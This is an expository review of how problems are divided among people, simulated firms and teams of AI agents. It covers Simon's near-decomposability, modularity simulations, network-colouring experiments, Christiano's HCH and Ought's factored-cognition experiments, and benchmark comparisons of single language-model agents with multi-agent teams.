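A problem is easiest to divide when its parts don't interact. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who learns nothing until all ten dials are right must try half of the 100^10 combinations on average, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in total. Ten burglars could then take one dial each and work without communicating.

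Simon calls a system like the faulty safe decomposable. In a nearly decomposable system, the interactions between parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building that is perfectly insulated from the outside, with good insulation between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Suppose one room has two cubicles at 10 and 20 degrees, and an identical room next door has two at 24 and 30. After a few hours, the first room will be at about 15 degrees throughout and the second at about 27. After a few days, the whole building will be at 21.

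Simon draws two general propositions from this. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict how temperatures in the building will change. He compares the boundaries between departments to the building's walls. If an organization's work is nearly decomposable, an engineer designing a bridge's piers needs detailed messages from her own team, but only a few totals, such as the weight of the deck, from the deck team.

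According to Simon, very few imaginable systems are nearly decomposable, but many systems in nature and society are. He suggests that this is because complex systems evolve much faster when they can build on stable smaller parts. A group facing a new problem can't rely on this argument, because the problem may not divide where the group's departments do. Heat also reaches the same final temperature whatever happens in each room first, whereas a group can stop at the wrong solution because of a single interaction between parts of the problem.

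### Two teams that both look finished

Suppose a company has two teams, and each can keep an old technical standard (0) or adopt a new one (1). The company's profit depends on both choices:

| | Team B chooses 0 | Team B chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Team A chooses 0** | 5 | 4 |
| **Team A chooses 1** | 4 | 9 |

Both teams start with 0. Like the two partners in the bakery, each team finds that changing its own half lowers profit, here from 5 to 4, and returns to 0. Each can truthfully report that it has tested its alternative and finished its part, but the company earns 5 when it could earn 9.

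Each profit in the table comes from three amounts: 2 whatever the teams do, 2 for each team that adopts the new standard, and 3 if the teams match. A team that switches alone earns the company 2 but loses it the 3 for matching. If matching were worth only 1, the four profits would be 3, 4, 4 and 7, and each team would switch without any discussion. So the teams can work separately as long as the interaction is weaker than the effect of each team's own choice.

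A link between the teams helps only if one of them uses it to propose a joint change. If Team B just reports that it is using 0, Team A has even more reason to keep 0. Alternatively, a coordinator can test the joint change with one more trial.

This requires many more tests as the number of teams grows. With ten teams, a coordinator has ten single changes to test, 45 changes by pairs of teams, and 1,024 combinations altogether. Looking for joint changes is practical only if she has some idea which teams affect each other.

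Even when no local optimum traps them, two teams can fail if they act at the same moment. Suppose Team A has 0 and Team B has 1, for a profit of 4. Team A could raise profit to 9 by switching to 1, while Team B could raise it to 5 by switching to 0. If both switch, they are mismatched again, with the standards reversed, and each has the same reason to switch back, so the cycle can continue forever. If they take turns, the first team to switch ends the mismatch, but the company gets 9 only if that team is A.

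### Too many modules or too few

Real designers usually don't know which decisions interact. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) used a variant of the NK model to simulate what happens when designers guess wrong. The simulated firms made 30 yes-or-no decisions, whose true structure was five modules of six. Decisions within a module affected each other strongly, and a few links ran between modules.

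The firms divided the same 30 decisions into between one and 30 modules. In every period, each module's team picked one of its decisions at random, worked out whether reversing it would improve the module's performance, and reversed it if so. All the teams did this at the same time, and none considered the effects on other modules.

| Modules the firm used | Decisions per module | Changes considered per period | Performance after 100 periods |
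|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 0.663 |
| 5 (the true structure) | 6 | 5 | 0.680 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | between 0.565 and 0.575 |

Measured from the score of about 0.5 that a random set of decisions gets, firms with 30 modules gained less than half as much as firms with five. Their performance rose and fell in cycles, much as the two teams kept reversing each other. When a small team improved its own decision, it made another team's worse. Firms with ten or 15 modules also did significantly worse than firms with five, while firms with three or six did not differ measurably from them.

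Firms with a single module improved slowly because they considered only one change per period, but after 1,000 periods they had reached 0.685, slightly above the level where the five-module firms had settled. In these runs, therefore, the right division mainly saved time. Ethiraj and Levinthal also warn that a firm with too few modules can settle too early on an inferior design, but there is little evidence of that in this comparison.

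They then let firms copy whole modules from each other. When copying was the only way to improve, having too many modules was better than having too few, because a firm that copies a small module replaces fewer good decisions along with the bad ones. When firms also searched within their modules, having too many was again worse than having too few. The five-module firms reached 0.718, while firms with 15 or 30 modules barely improved on their starting point. Copying works best when modules stay the same for a while, and the small teams kept changing theirs.

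Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who are unsure how many modules to use should err towards integration, meaning fewer modules. They estimate that performance falls by 0.0059 for each module too few and by 0.0075 for each module too many. They call the difference significant, but their test divides it by the difference between the two standard errors, which overstates its certainty. The stronger reason for their advice is that a firm can have at most four modules too few but as many as 25 too many.

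The model also favours integration by leaving out its main drawback, the work of gathering information. A single team in the simulation can judge how a change affects all 30 decisions without reading or writing a message. A real team would need to collect that information, and the person collecting it could become as overloaded as the hub in Shaw's arithmetic problems.

Still, dividing a design too confidently does cause this kind of trouble. Ethiraj and Levinthal quote an account of Intel's development of the Itanium processor, in which as many as 500 people worked in groups that did not know exactly how their pieces would fit together. When the project's leaders first combined the modules in mid-1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. Intel solved this by moving to a new manufacturing process. When engineers then began speeding up the slowest signals, they found that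 a change in one module could force several hundred other people to rework theirs.

### Departments and their head

One remedy is to keep the departments and put someone above them who compares their proposals. Rivkin and Siggelkow (2003), in *Balancing Search and Stability*, simulated firms with a hierarchy that reviews proposals from subordinates. They argue that a firm must search widely for a good set of decisions but also stop changing once it has found one. Organizational features that widen the search are therefore more valuable when other features keep the firm stable.

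How much the head can add depends on which options the teams send her. If the two teams in the example each send only their best option, she sees 0 and 0 and has nothing to compare. If each sends both options, she can compare all four combinations and find the 9. But if ten teams each send two options, she faces 1,024 combinations, so the teams have to filter their proposals, and they may drop an option that looks bad by itself but is half of a good joint change.

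Having the departments consider more options may not solve this. Siggelkow and Rivkin (2006), in *When exploration backfires*, found in a simulation that more exploration at the lower levels of an organization can reduce exploration overall, and can lower performance in environments that require broad search. The filter could be one cause. A manager who has looked at only two options sends both to the head, but one who has looked at twenty sends the two that best suit her own department, and these are less likely to include an option that is worse for her department but helps another.

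### Dividing for a time

Firms can also benefit from letting departments ignore each other for a while before reintegrating them. Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003), in *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, simulated firms that had to find a new set of activities after their environment changed. Some firms made all decisions centrally, some left them to two independent divisions, and some began with two divisions and later reintegrated. When interactions among activities were pervasive, the firms that divided temporarily did best in the long run.

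The two-team example shows how division can help. Suppose that the starting profit of 5 consists of 2 earned by Team A and 3 earned by Team B. If A switches alone, A earns 3 and B earns 1, for a total of 4. A central manager who tests one change at a time would reject this switch, but Team A would accept it if judged only by its own results, since it gains 1. Team B can then raise its own earnings from 1 to 4 by switching too, which also raises A's earnings to 5 and brings the company's profit to 9.

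A's selfish move happened to lead to higher total profit. With other numbers, A would have gained only at B's expense, or the two divisions would have kept disturbing each other, as they do with too many modules. Reintegration deals with both problems because the firm then accepts only changes that raise total profit. Division gives the firm a new starting point, which it can improve on after reintegration.

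People in Bernstein and colleagues' groups also worked apart before seeing each other's solutions, but each person had a complete route. A group that divides up the problem has more to do when it comes back together, because the parts may not fit.

### Colouring a network together

The most direct experiments on divided labour among people use a colouring game. Each player sits at one point in a network and picks a colour, and the group succeeds when no two linked players have the same colour. *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks* (Kearns, Suri and Montfort, 2006) compares the game to assigning rooms to events in a university department. Events that overlap in time need different rooms, and lecturers often resolve clashes by asking each other to move.

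A small case shows why the game is hard. Six players sit in a ring, and each can choose red or green. Their colors, in order, are red, green, green, red, green, red. The second and third players clash, and so do the sixth and first. No single change reduces the number of clashes. If the second player switches to red, she stops clashing with the third but starts clashing with the first, so there are still two clashes. If the first player then switches to green, no clashes remain. Players therefore have to pass a clash along until it meets another one, which can take many moves on a long ring.

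Kearns and colleagues had 38 students play at once, with five minutes per game and only as many colours as the network required. Some networks were rings, with or without extra links (chords) across them. In the "leader cycle", two players had links to many others. The researchers built the two "preferential attachment" networks by adding players one at a time, each more likely to link to players who already had many links, which creates hubs.

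| Network | Colours | Average links per player | Average path length | Games solved | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 5 of 6 | 144 |
| Ring with 5 chords | 2 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 7 of 7 | 121 |
| Ring with 20 chords | 2 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 6 of 6 | 66 |
| Leader cycle | 2 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 7 of 7 | 41 |
| Preferential attachment, 2 links per new player | 3 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2 of 6 | 220 |
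| Preferential attachment, 3 links per new player | 4 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 4 of 6 | 155 |

The times count an unsolved game as 300 seconds. Among the four ring-based networks, groups were faster when paths were shorter, probably because clashes had less distance to travel. A simple computer rule that repeatedly picked a clashing player and changed her colour needed more changes when paths were shorter, from 378 on the plain ring to 8,797 on the leader cycle. People must have used the extra links in a way the rule did not, such as by giving way to well-connected neighbours, a strategy that players mentioned 39 times in the exit survey.

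Preferential attachment looks much harder in the table, but the results depended heavily on what players could see. In some games they saw only their neighbours' colours, in others they also saw how many links each neighbour had, and in the rest they saw the whole network. From the numbers that Kearns and colleagues report, we can infer that groups on the two preferential attachment networks solved all four games when players saw only colours, two of four when they also saw link counts, and none of four when they saw the whole network. On the ring-based networks, more information made groups faster. With so few games the exact rates are uncertain, but the players clearly didn't fail for lack of information.

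Kearns and colleagues suggest that the full view overloaded players or distracted them from their own neighbourhoods. A ring has only two possible solutions, so 38 people looking at the same picture can easily see which one is closer. On the other networks, each person may see a different way forward. A full view does not seem to handicap one person solving the whole problem. In *From “In” to “Over”*, individuals who could see whole networks performed impressively when they had to solve problems on them alone, including colouring.

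Players also dealt with dead ends by making things temporarily worse. In the 38 games, Kearns and colleagues counted 181 cases in which a player who had a colour free of clashes chose one that clashed. Many players said they did this deliberately when the group seemed stuck. Lazer and Friedman's simulated members never deliberately choose a worse solution.

### When players want different solutions

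Everyone in a firm may want the parts to fit together, but each department may want the others to do the adjusting. McCubbins, Paturi and Weller (2009), in *Connected Coordination*, added this conflict to a colouring game with 16 players, two colours and a three-minute limit. In some games every player earned $1 if the group succeeded. In others, players with one of the colours also earned a bonus. A ring of 16 players has two solutions, and a different half of the players would get the bonus in each.

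The five networks ranged from a plain ring, with two links per player, to a leader network with an average of 3.6. The other three were two rings joined by one link, a ring with six chords, and two rings in which each player also had a partner in the other ring. With equal payments, groups managed to coordinate whatever the network. With unequal payments, the network mattered a good deal, and groups with more links did better. More links may help players see sooner that most of the group has settled on the solution they don't prefer, and that holding out would cost them the dollar too.

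More links do not always help in a colouring game, because a link lets two players see each other's colours but also forbids them to choose the same one. In a two-colour game on a connected network, an added link can leave the number of solutions unchanged. Four players in a row have two solutions, and joining the two ends into a ring still leaves two. With three colours, three players in a row have 12 solutions, and joining the ends cuts them to six.

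Enemark, McCubbins and colleagues (2011) tested this distinction and found that links that add constraints can make coordination harder, even though they let players see more. Links that add no constraints make it easier. The ring-based networks of Kearns and colleagues, and all the networks in the 2009 experiment, needed only two colours, so their extra links added no constraints. This may partly explain why the preferential attachment networks, which needed three or four colours, were harder, although the researchers changed the number of colours and the arrangement of links at the same time.

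When a team divides real work, communication and dependence are separate. Two departments can start talking without making their decisions depend on each other, and some of the Itanium groups depended on each other without talking. A new reporting line is more like the harmless link if it only carries information, and the harmful one if each department must now get the other's approval.

Groups may also need to know something about their network to benefit from its better-connected members. Weller and McCubbins (2019), in *Coordination, Communication, and Information*, found that groups coordinated more easily with more links and with more information about the network's structure. Highly connected members could help only when the others knew enough to identify them.

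## Tree-shaped reasoning: factored cognition compared with richer networks

The teams and departments in the last section kept their parts of the work for a long time, and most could see some of what the others were doing. Factored cognition divides the work further, giving each worker only one question and a short time to answer it.

### One question down, one answer up

HCH is the limiting case. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defines it through an imaginary man, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives whatever answer Hugh would give if he could use the machine himself, so in effect Hugh consults copies of himself. Christiano proposed HCH as the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely.

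A reader commenting on Christiano's text describes how it could work on a mathematical conjecture. Hugh can't prove the conjecture, but he sees that he could if he had three lemmas (smaller results used in the proof), so he asks for each one separately. The copy of Hugh who gets the first lemma can't prove it either and asks for three smaller ones. Eventually a copy gets a lemma he can prove directly. The proofs then travel back up, and each copy uses the ones he receives to answer his own question, or reports that he made no progress.

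The scheme works only if questions get smaller further down the tree. Suppose Hugh answers "Is there life on Mars?" by asking the machine the same question and repeating its reply. Then a machine that always answers yes fits the definition, as does one that always answers no. Christiano accepts that HCH has no unique definition in such cases, and that ruling out the bad solutions would take further work.

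As a communication network, HCH is a tree. If each worker above the bottom level asks four sub-questions and there are two levels below the top, the tree has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 workers and 20 of the 210 possible links. Siblings (workers with the same parent) are not linked to each other.

| Network of 21 workers | Links | Average path length | Longest path | Most messages one worker reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
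| Tree | 20 | 3.0 | 4 | 5 |
| Wheel | 20 | 1.9 | 2 | 20 |
| All-channel | 210 | 1.0 | 1 | 20 |

The last column assumes one message in each direction on every link. A worker in the middle of the tree reads one question and four answers, however deep the tree is. With ten levels and ten sub-questions per worker, there would be about 1.1 billion workers, and none would read more than eleven messages.

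A reader asked Christiano what a tree of that size could do if each worker had one day. He guessed that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to roughly general relativity if workers could also send each other pointers (described below), but he said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. If that is right, no single worker would ever understand the theory, and the understanding would have to be spread across many workers. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly described it as a bottleneck that each copy runs for at most a day in total.

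### The case for small, isolated workers

Christiano and Ought want trees mainly because people could supervise them. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Christiano describes his plan as building weak agents that do nothing troublesome internally, combining them in a way that adds ability without adding trouble, and repeating the process. A person who answers short questions is a natural place to start. As a practical reason, one reader of *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) notes that developers can collect many examples of what a person does in ten minutes but very few of what a person does in ten years. The developers would train a model to imitate the person, let several copies of the model work together, and train the next model to imitate the group.

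Language models may also reason better when they see less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models reason at less length about a mathematics or science problem when it comes with irrelevant material than when they get it alone. But a system can also split a problem into pieces that are too small. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) suggests that there is a limit to how much reasoning a model can do reliably in one go, and that a system with pieces much smaller than that limit spends its effort summarizing its progress. Nobody knows yet how large the best piece is, or whether it grows as models improve.

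Small steps are also easier to check. Ought distinguishes process-based systems, in which people understand how the task breaks down and supervise each step, from outcome-based systems, which developers train on final results. Supervising the steps is most useful when the final result is hard to judge, as with a plan whose effects will take ten years to appear. A supervisor who reads everything in the 21-worker tree reads 20 questions and 20 answers, whereas the all-channel network would produce 420 messages even if each worker sent only one to every other worker.

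The last part of the case is that workers stay independent, meaning they have little chance to coordinate. (Shaw used "independence" for something nearly opposite, the freedom of action that a position allows.) A worker who sees only a sub-question knows too little to steer the final answer. In the discussion of the relay experiment, one commenter compares this to a bureaucracy in which everyone just does their job, so an observer can see what is going on by following the official flow of information. The commenter adds that training doesn't produce such workers by default.

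None of this implies that a tree solves problems better than other networks, and Christiano doesn't claim that it does. In a buildable version, a prediction algorithm would replace Hugh. The system couldn't be more capable than that algorithm, and Christiano says he doesn't know whether it would be as capable. He also sees a tension between ability and safety, since a more guarded Hugh makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect what he wants. Someone who values supervision enough could therefore prefer a tree that performs worse than a richer network, depending on how much worse.

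### Ways to loosen the tree

Several variants restore some of what the basic tree removes. In one, a sub-worker stays available after answering so that the parent can ask follow-up questions. This adds messages but no links, and it lets the parent resolve unclear answers, which are a common problem. In the truck experiments, a hub who received an unlabelled number could write back to ask what it referred to, but a parent in the basic tree can only put a new question to a new worker who knows nothing about the first one.

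Another variant uses pointers. A pointer is a label that stands for a text, and a worker can pass it on without opening it. Suppose a worker has ten minutes and a 300-page lease, and needs to know whether the tenant may sublet. He can ask, "Does the lease at #3 allow the tenant at #7 to sublet?" The sub-worker opens #3, finds a list of chapters with a pointer to each, and sends the pointers for the likely chapters further down. Workers in the middle of the tree can then pass on far more than they can read, although they still have to decide which pointer goes to whom.

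Workers could also reuse each other's answers. In the mathematical example, copies in different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times because they can't see that it has already been proved. A shared store of questions and answers would prevent this, and it would save work without changing the results if every copy answered a given question the same way. But when answers vary, as they do with real people, the store spreads one worker's mistake to every branch where the same question comes up, and nobody else gets a chance to answer it correctly.

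The most radical change is to let workers edit a common document, which Ought prefers to avoid for a reason it gives in its taxonomy. As long as everything goes through the parent, each worker has a clear instruction: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." Once an edit can affect distant parts of the tree without going through the parent, it is less clear what a worker should do. Ought sees this as the main drawback of a richer network, in addition to the extra reading.

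### What the earlier results imply for trees

None of the earlier experiments used an HCH tree, and their results apply to such trees to varying degrees. In the table, "direct" means the inference follows from the shape of the tree, and "by analogy" means it rests on results from people or simulations arranged differently. "Unsupported" means the earlier result gives no good reason to believe the inference.

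| Earlier result | Possible inference for a tree | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A hub saturates when everyone reports to it | Recursion limits how much each worker has to read | Direct |
| Wheel groups organized themselves faster than circle groups | Workers in a tree lose no time in finding their roles | By analogy |
| Slow networks kept solutions varied in Lazer and Friedman's model | Isolated siblings keep a tree from settling too early | By analogy, if siblings work on the same question |
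| Subgroups without outside contact did badly in Fang and colleagues' model | A discovery helps only its own branch unless an ancestor passes it on | Direct for the path, by analogy for the harm |
| Firms with too many modules kept undoing their own improvements | Sub-questions that affect each other need a parent who knows it | Direct for the need, by analogy for the loss |
| Groups did best where members could show that an answer was right | A root that can't recognize a good answer can't use it | By analogy |
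| Four of Zollman's five most reliable six-person networks were trees | Dividing reasoning as a tree makes it reliable | Unsupported |
| Rim members of a wheel disliked their jobs and did less | Workers at the bottom of a tree will lose motivation | Unsupported for copies of a model |

Zollman's result is the easiest to misapply to HCH because it also concerns trees. In Zollman's study, trees did well because they slowed the spread of misleading evidence among scientists working on the same question. That mechanism mostly doesn't apply to HCH, where workers answer different questions and send each other conclusions.

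The same difference limits the argument about variety. Siblings who answer different questions don't produce competing solutions, so keeping them apart doesn't preserve variety. A parent can get variety by giving one question to four workers, and can then start a second round in which four new workers each see the best results of the first. This resembles the intermittent contact that helped the groups in Bernstein and colleagues' study, but the parent has to arrange it.

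Constraints between branches are harder to handle. Take the last section's two teams, who gain only if both switch to the new standard. Suppose a parent asks one worker what Team A should do and another what Team B should do, and tells each that both teams now use the old standard. Both workers will answer "keep the old standard". If the parent instead asks the first worker for A's best choice under each of B's options, the answer will include the joint switch and its higher profit, which solves the problem. This adds one line to the question, but the parent has to suspect the interaction before anyone has looked at the parts. With ten teams, the question would have to cover 512 combinations of the other nine teams' choices.

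Trees handle interacting sub-questions less well when those sub-questions are at the bottom of different branches. A fact that matters to both reaches the other branch only if four people in turn judge it worth mentioning: the worker who finds it, that worker's parent, the root, and the parent on the other side. If each passes it on with probability 0.8, it arrives 41% of the time, compared with 80% over a direct link. This is the strongest argument for links between siblings or branches, but it doesn't apply when the sub-questions are independent.

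A tree has one good way to handle the problem of recognition. A root that can't judge a long proof can ask sub-workers to check individual steps. Each sub-worker must then be able to tell whether a step is right from seeing that step alone.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotes, and a second expert added quotes that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step, either a subclaim with its quotes or the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the argument passed only if the judges accepted every step.

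Of the 51 arguments, 49 had enough judgments for the full analysis. Judges who saw only a claim guessed correctly in 20 of 51 cases, so the claims alone were of little help.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotes, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

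These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data, separately for each row. Under a simpler rule, requiring roughly three-quarters or more of the judgments to be above 50%, judges accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. They were right on 28 of 49 claims, only three more than if they had called every claim false. The data also don't show that two levels of argument worked better than one.

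In eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotes called them "kids" and "brats", which fits, but elsewhere in the review it is clear that they are adults, one of them a college graduate. A reader of the whole review sees this easily, but no short quote conveys it, and each judge had at most about 200 characters of rebuttal. Adding judges doesn't help much with such an error, since they all see the same incomplete step.

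In other cases the argument failed at the step from subclaims to claim. One claim held that a reviewer was glad a film's *political* statement had spread around the world. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it had spread, but the reviewer was glad about its artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap, and the rebutter could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotes. One sentence from someone who had read the review would have been enough to explain it. This is some evidence that richer messages would help, with or without more links.

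Requiring every step to pass also rejects a larger share of sound arguments as they get longer. If judges accept a sound step 90% of the time, a sound argument with four steps passes 66% of the time and one with 21 steps only 11%. For the longer argument to pass 90% of the time, judges would have to accept about 99.5% of sound steps. An early test with the language model GPT-3 showed the same effect. According to figures on the EleutherAI research group's blog, when the model worked through nested arithmetic one operation at a time, it got 66% right at one level of nesting, 39% at two and 17% at three. When it answered at once, it got only 15%, 4% and 2%.

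Ought's experiment shows that people who see only fragments can catch some bad arguments. It had no comparison group that discussed the arguments and no judges who read the whole review, so it can't show how a tree compares with another network. The researchers list as flaws that Ought's own staff wrote the claims and that they chose ones that suited small trees.

### Programming in relay

Ought's other published experiment used a chain. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing short programs. Each player had ten minutes with a problem, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to somebody new. The idea came from the programmer Buck Shlegeris. In a progress update, Ought (2018) explained that it wanted to see how people would divide problems without having to use a tree of questions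 and answers, which its other software, Mosaic, enforced.

The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. The result is less bad than it sounds, because many of the relays stopped too early. Others had plenty of time. One problem went through 41 players over nearly seven hours of work, and failed at least partly because of one wrong line of code that none of them found. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that.

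One participant recalled sometimes spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document with no clear next step. Turns went well when there was a task a player could do without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players began to label their notes so that others would know what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying up. Players learned to divide the work, but slowly, and they had to do it during the game.

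Goldhaber and Evans, who made no rigorous comparison, conclude only that relay is probably less efficient than solo work for inexperienced players on such problems. The evidence about HCH is weaker still, because every relay player saw the whole problem and the document grew without limit, while a worker in a tree gets one small question. By analogy, though, handing over work in a tree should also take time, and a short time limit should also leave nobody able to find an error that depends on several parts at once.

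### The objection from human organizations

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued, in a post he described as deliberately one-sided, that nobody needed such experiments to see that the approach would fail, because companies and bureaucracies divide up thinking all the time and do it badly. HCH's defenders say that its workers, unlike bureaucrats, would all be trying to help. Wentworth answered that most bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help too. He thinks good intentions don't solve the shortage of coordination and of people who can translate between specialists.

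He gave the example of a business owner and a lawyer who draft a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs, the lawyer knows the law, and both want a good contract. He expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to write a much better one, and he reported seeing the same with product designers who can program. He argued that centuries of demand for a way to combine expertise split between people have not produced one. Another contributor described engineering teams of ten whose members had to explain things to each other constantly, because the best fix for a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm. He expected such a project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

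Someone objected that companies achieve things that individuals can't. Wentworth agreed, but said that a company can let one person do a very large part of the thinking, which factored cognition rules out. He also narrowed his claim, saying that many problems divide well, as assembly lines show, but that a project fails if it contains even one essential sub-problem that people can't divide without missing something crucial.

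The researcher Wei Dai replied that economists trace most of the inefficiency of organizations to people having different interests, and copies of one person would have the same interests. Wentworth doubted that differing interests were the main cause, because he had worked in start-ups of about twenty people who broadly shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant supported him with the example of a shared house where everyone was honest about their exposure to Covid. The housemates still saved hours of negotiation by putting a price on risk, because none of them could easily tell how much a rule would burden somebody else.

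Wentworth also warned that a worker far down the tree may come up with a wrong but compelling argument, and that each parent it convinces will pass it up. In a very large tree, the messages that reach the top could be those best at getting passed on. Others suggested that workers could run experiments to check their beliefs, or spend nearly all their time criticizing each other's answers. Nobody in the exchange had measurements, so both the danger and the remedies are unsupported for now.

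Wentworth's examples fit the simulations of badly divided firms and the troubles of the Itanium project. They are strongest for problems whose interactions nobody can foresee, and weaker as evidence about trees in particular. Real organizations have meetings, corridors and telephones, and they still struggle, which suggests that adding links to a tree wouldn't solve every problem. Organizations also rarely rehearse their methods of working together, and the relay players made up theirs as they went along. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted before the relay games that a hard puzzle would take more than fifty times as long by relay as for one person. He still expected copies of one model to do better than an office, partly because a method of working together has to be designed only once for all the copies, while a company must teach it to every employee. Wentworth accepted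 this point, but replied that such methods should then be central to the proposals and that people should already be testing them on humans.

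## Trees and meshes of language-model agents: measured results

Wentworth's challenge concerned people, but researchers have since tested the same choice with language models. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a web search, reads the result and decides what to do next. A single agent keeps everything it has found in one running record. Agents in a team each keep their own record, so they can share only what fits into messages.

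### One agent and four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team.

| Arrangement | Links | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | One agent does everything |
| Independent | Each agent to a final step | Three agents each do the task, and the final step joins their outputs without comparing them |
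| Centralized (hub) | Hub to each worker | An orchestrator divides the task among three workers and checks their results, for up to five rounds |
| Decentralized (peers) | Everyone to everyone | Three agents debate for three rounds |
| Hybrid | Hub to each worker, and some links between workers | An orchestrator directs workers who can also write to each other |

The hub team is a four-member wheel, which is also a tree with one level below the root. The peer team is a small all-channel network, which engineers call a mesh. The hub's workers stay for several rounds, which makes their job easier than that of workers in HCH, but they cannot create workers of their own.

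Kim and colleagues ran all five arrangements on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations. Five of the benchmarks gave these averages, with the teams' results shown as changes relative to the single agent:

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Hub | Peers |
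|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

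The largest gain was from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the largest loss was from 56.8% to 17.0%. The peers' 9.2% gain on web navigation is only 2.9 percentage points. On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time. Independent agents did 1.7% better and the hub team 19.2% worse.

The agents' records show why finance and crafting differ so much. In a merger analysis, one worker can read the news while another searches the company's filings and a third studies the effect on operations. None needs the others' results until the end. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. A hub team gave the lookup to one agent and the crafting to another, and had a third check an inventory that everyone could already see. Each step depended on the one before, so dividing the work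 only added messages.

Teams of peers scored higher than teams with a hub on three of the five benchmarks in the table and lower on the other two, with gaps of at most about five points. On these tasks, having a team mattered much more than whether its members communicated through a hub.

Kim and colleagues' comparison of teams with single agents may not have held computation equal. They report that every arrangement had the same budget of reasoning tokens (the word fragments a model writes while it thinks), about 4,800 per task on average. But they also report that hub teams had about a third as many successes per token as single agents at almost the same success rate, which would require about three times as many tokens. The budget may have covered the agents' reasoning but left out some of the messages, in which case the teams' gains partly reflect extra computation.

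### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues' best-known result is that teams stop paying off once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. It comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 combinations. Kim and colleagues calculate the threshold from two of its terms, leaving out a smaller one for how much the agents' work overlaps. With *b* as the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average, these two terms make the effect of adding agents proportional to

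0.040 − 0.236 × *b*

This is zero when *b* is 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that point, the two terms together predict that more agents will lower the score.

The threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second number were exact, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The second number is also uncertain, because all the runs on one benchmark share its peculiarities and there are only six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value of the second number rose from 0.004 to 0.105. They still call this saturation their most robust finding, because the term for the single agent's score alone remained significant. But that term is positive and shows only that teams also do better on tasks that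 a single agent finds easier.

They also checked the rule on the 16 pairs of model and benchmark from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and it correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of them. But each pair had only 20 tasks, so the scores have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The check is also slightly biased in the rule's favour, because a single agent that scores well by luck is more likely both to pass 45% and to beat the team.

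Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service, where a simulated customer reveals information gradually and may ask for things the company's policy forbids. Their hub talked to the customer and had two helpers, one that read and changed the database and one that advised on policy. Across about 7,950 conversations and six models, the hub team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 comparisons that passed their validity checks. In two cases the single agent was weak enough for the rule to predict a gain, but the team lost by 13 and 22 points. With no limit on its token use, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times the single agent's usual number of tokens.

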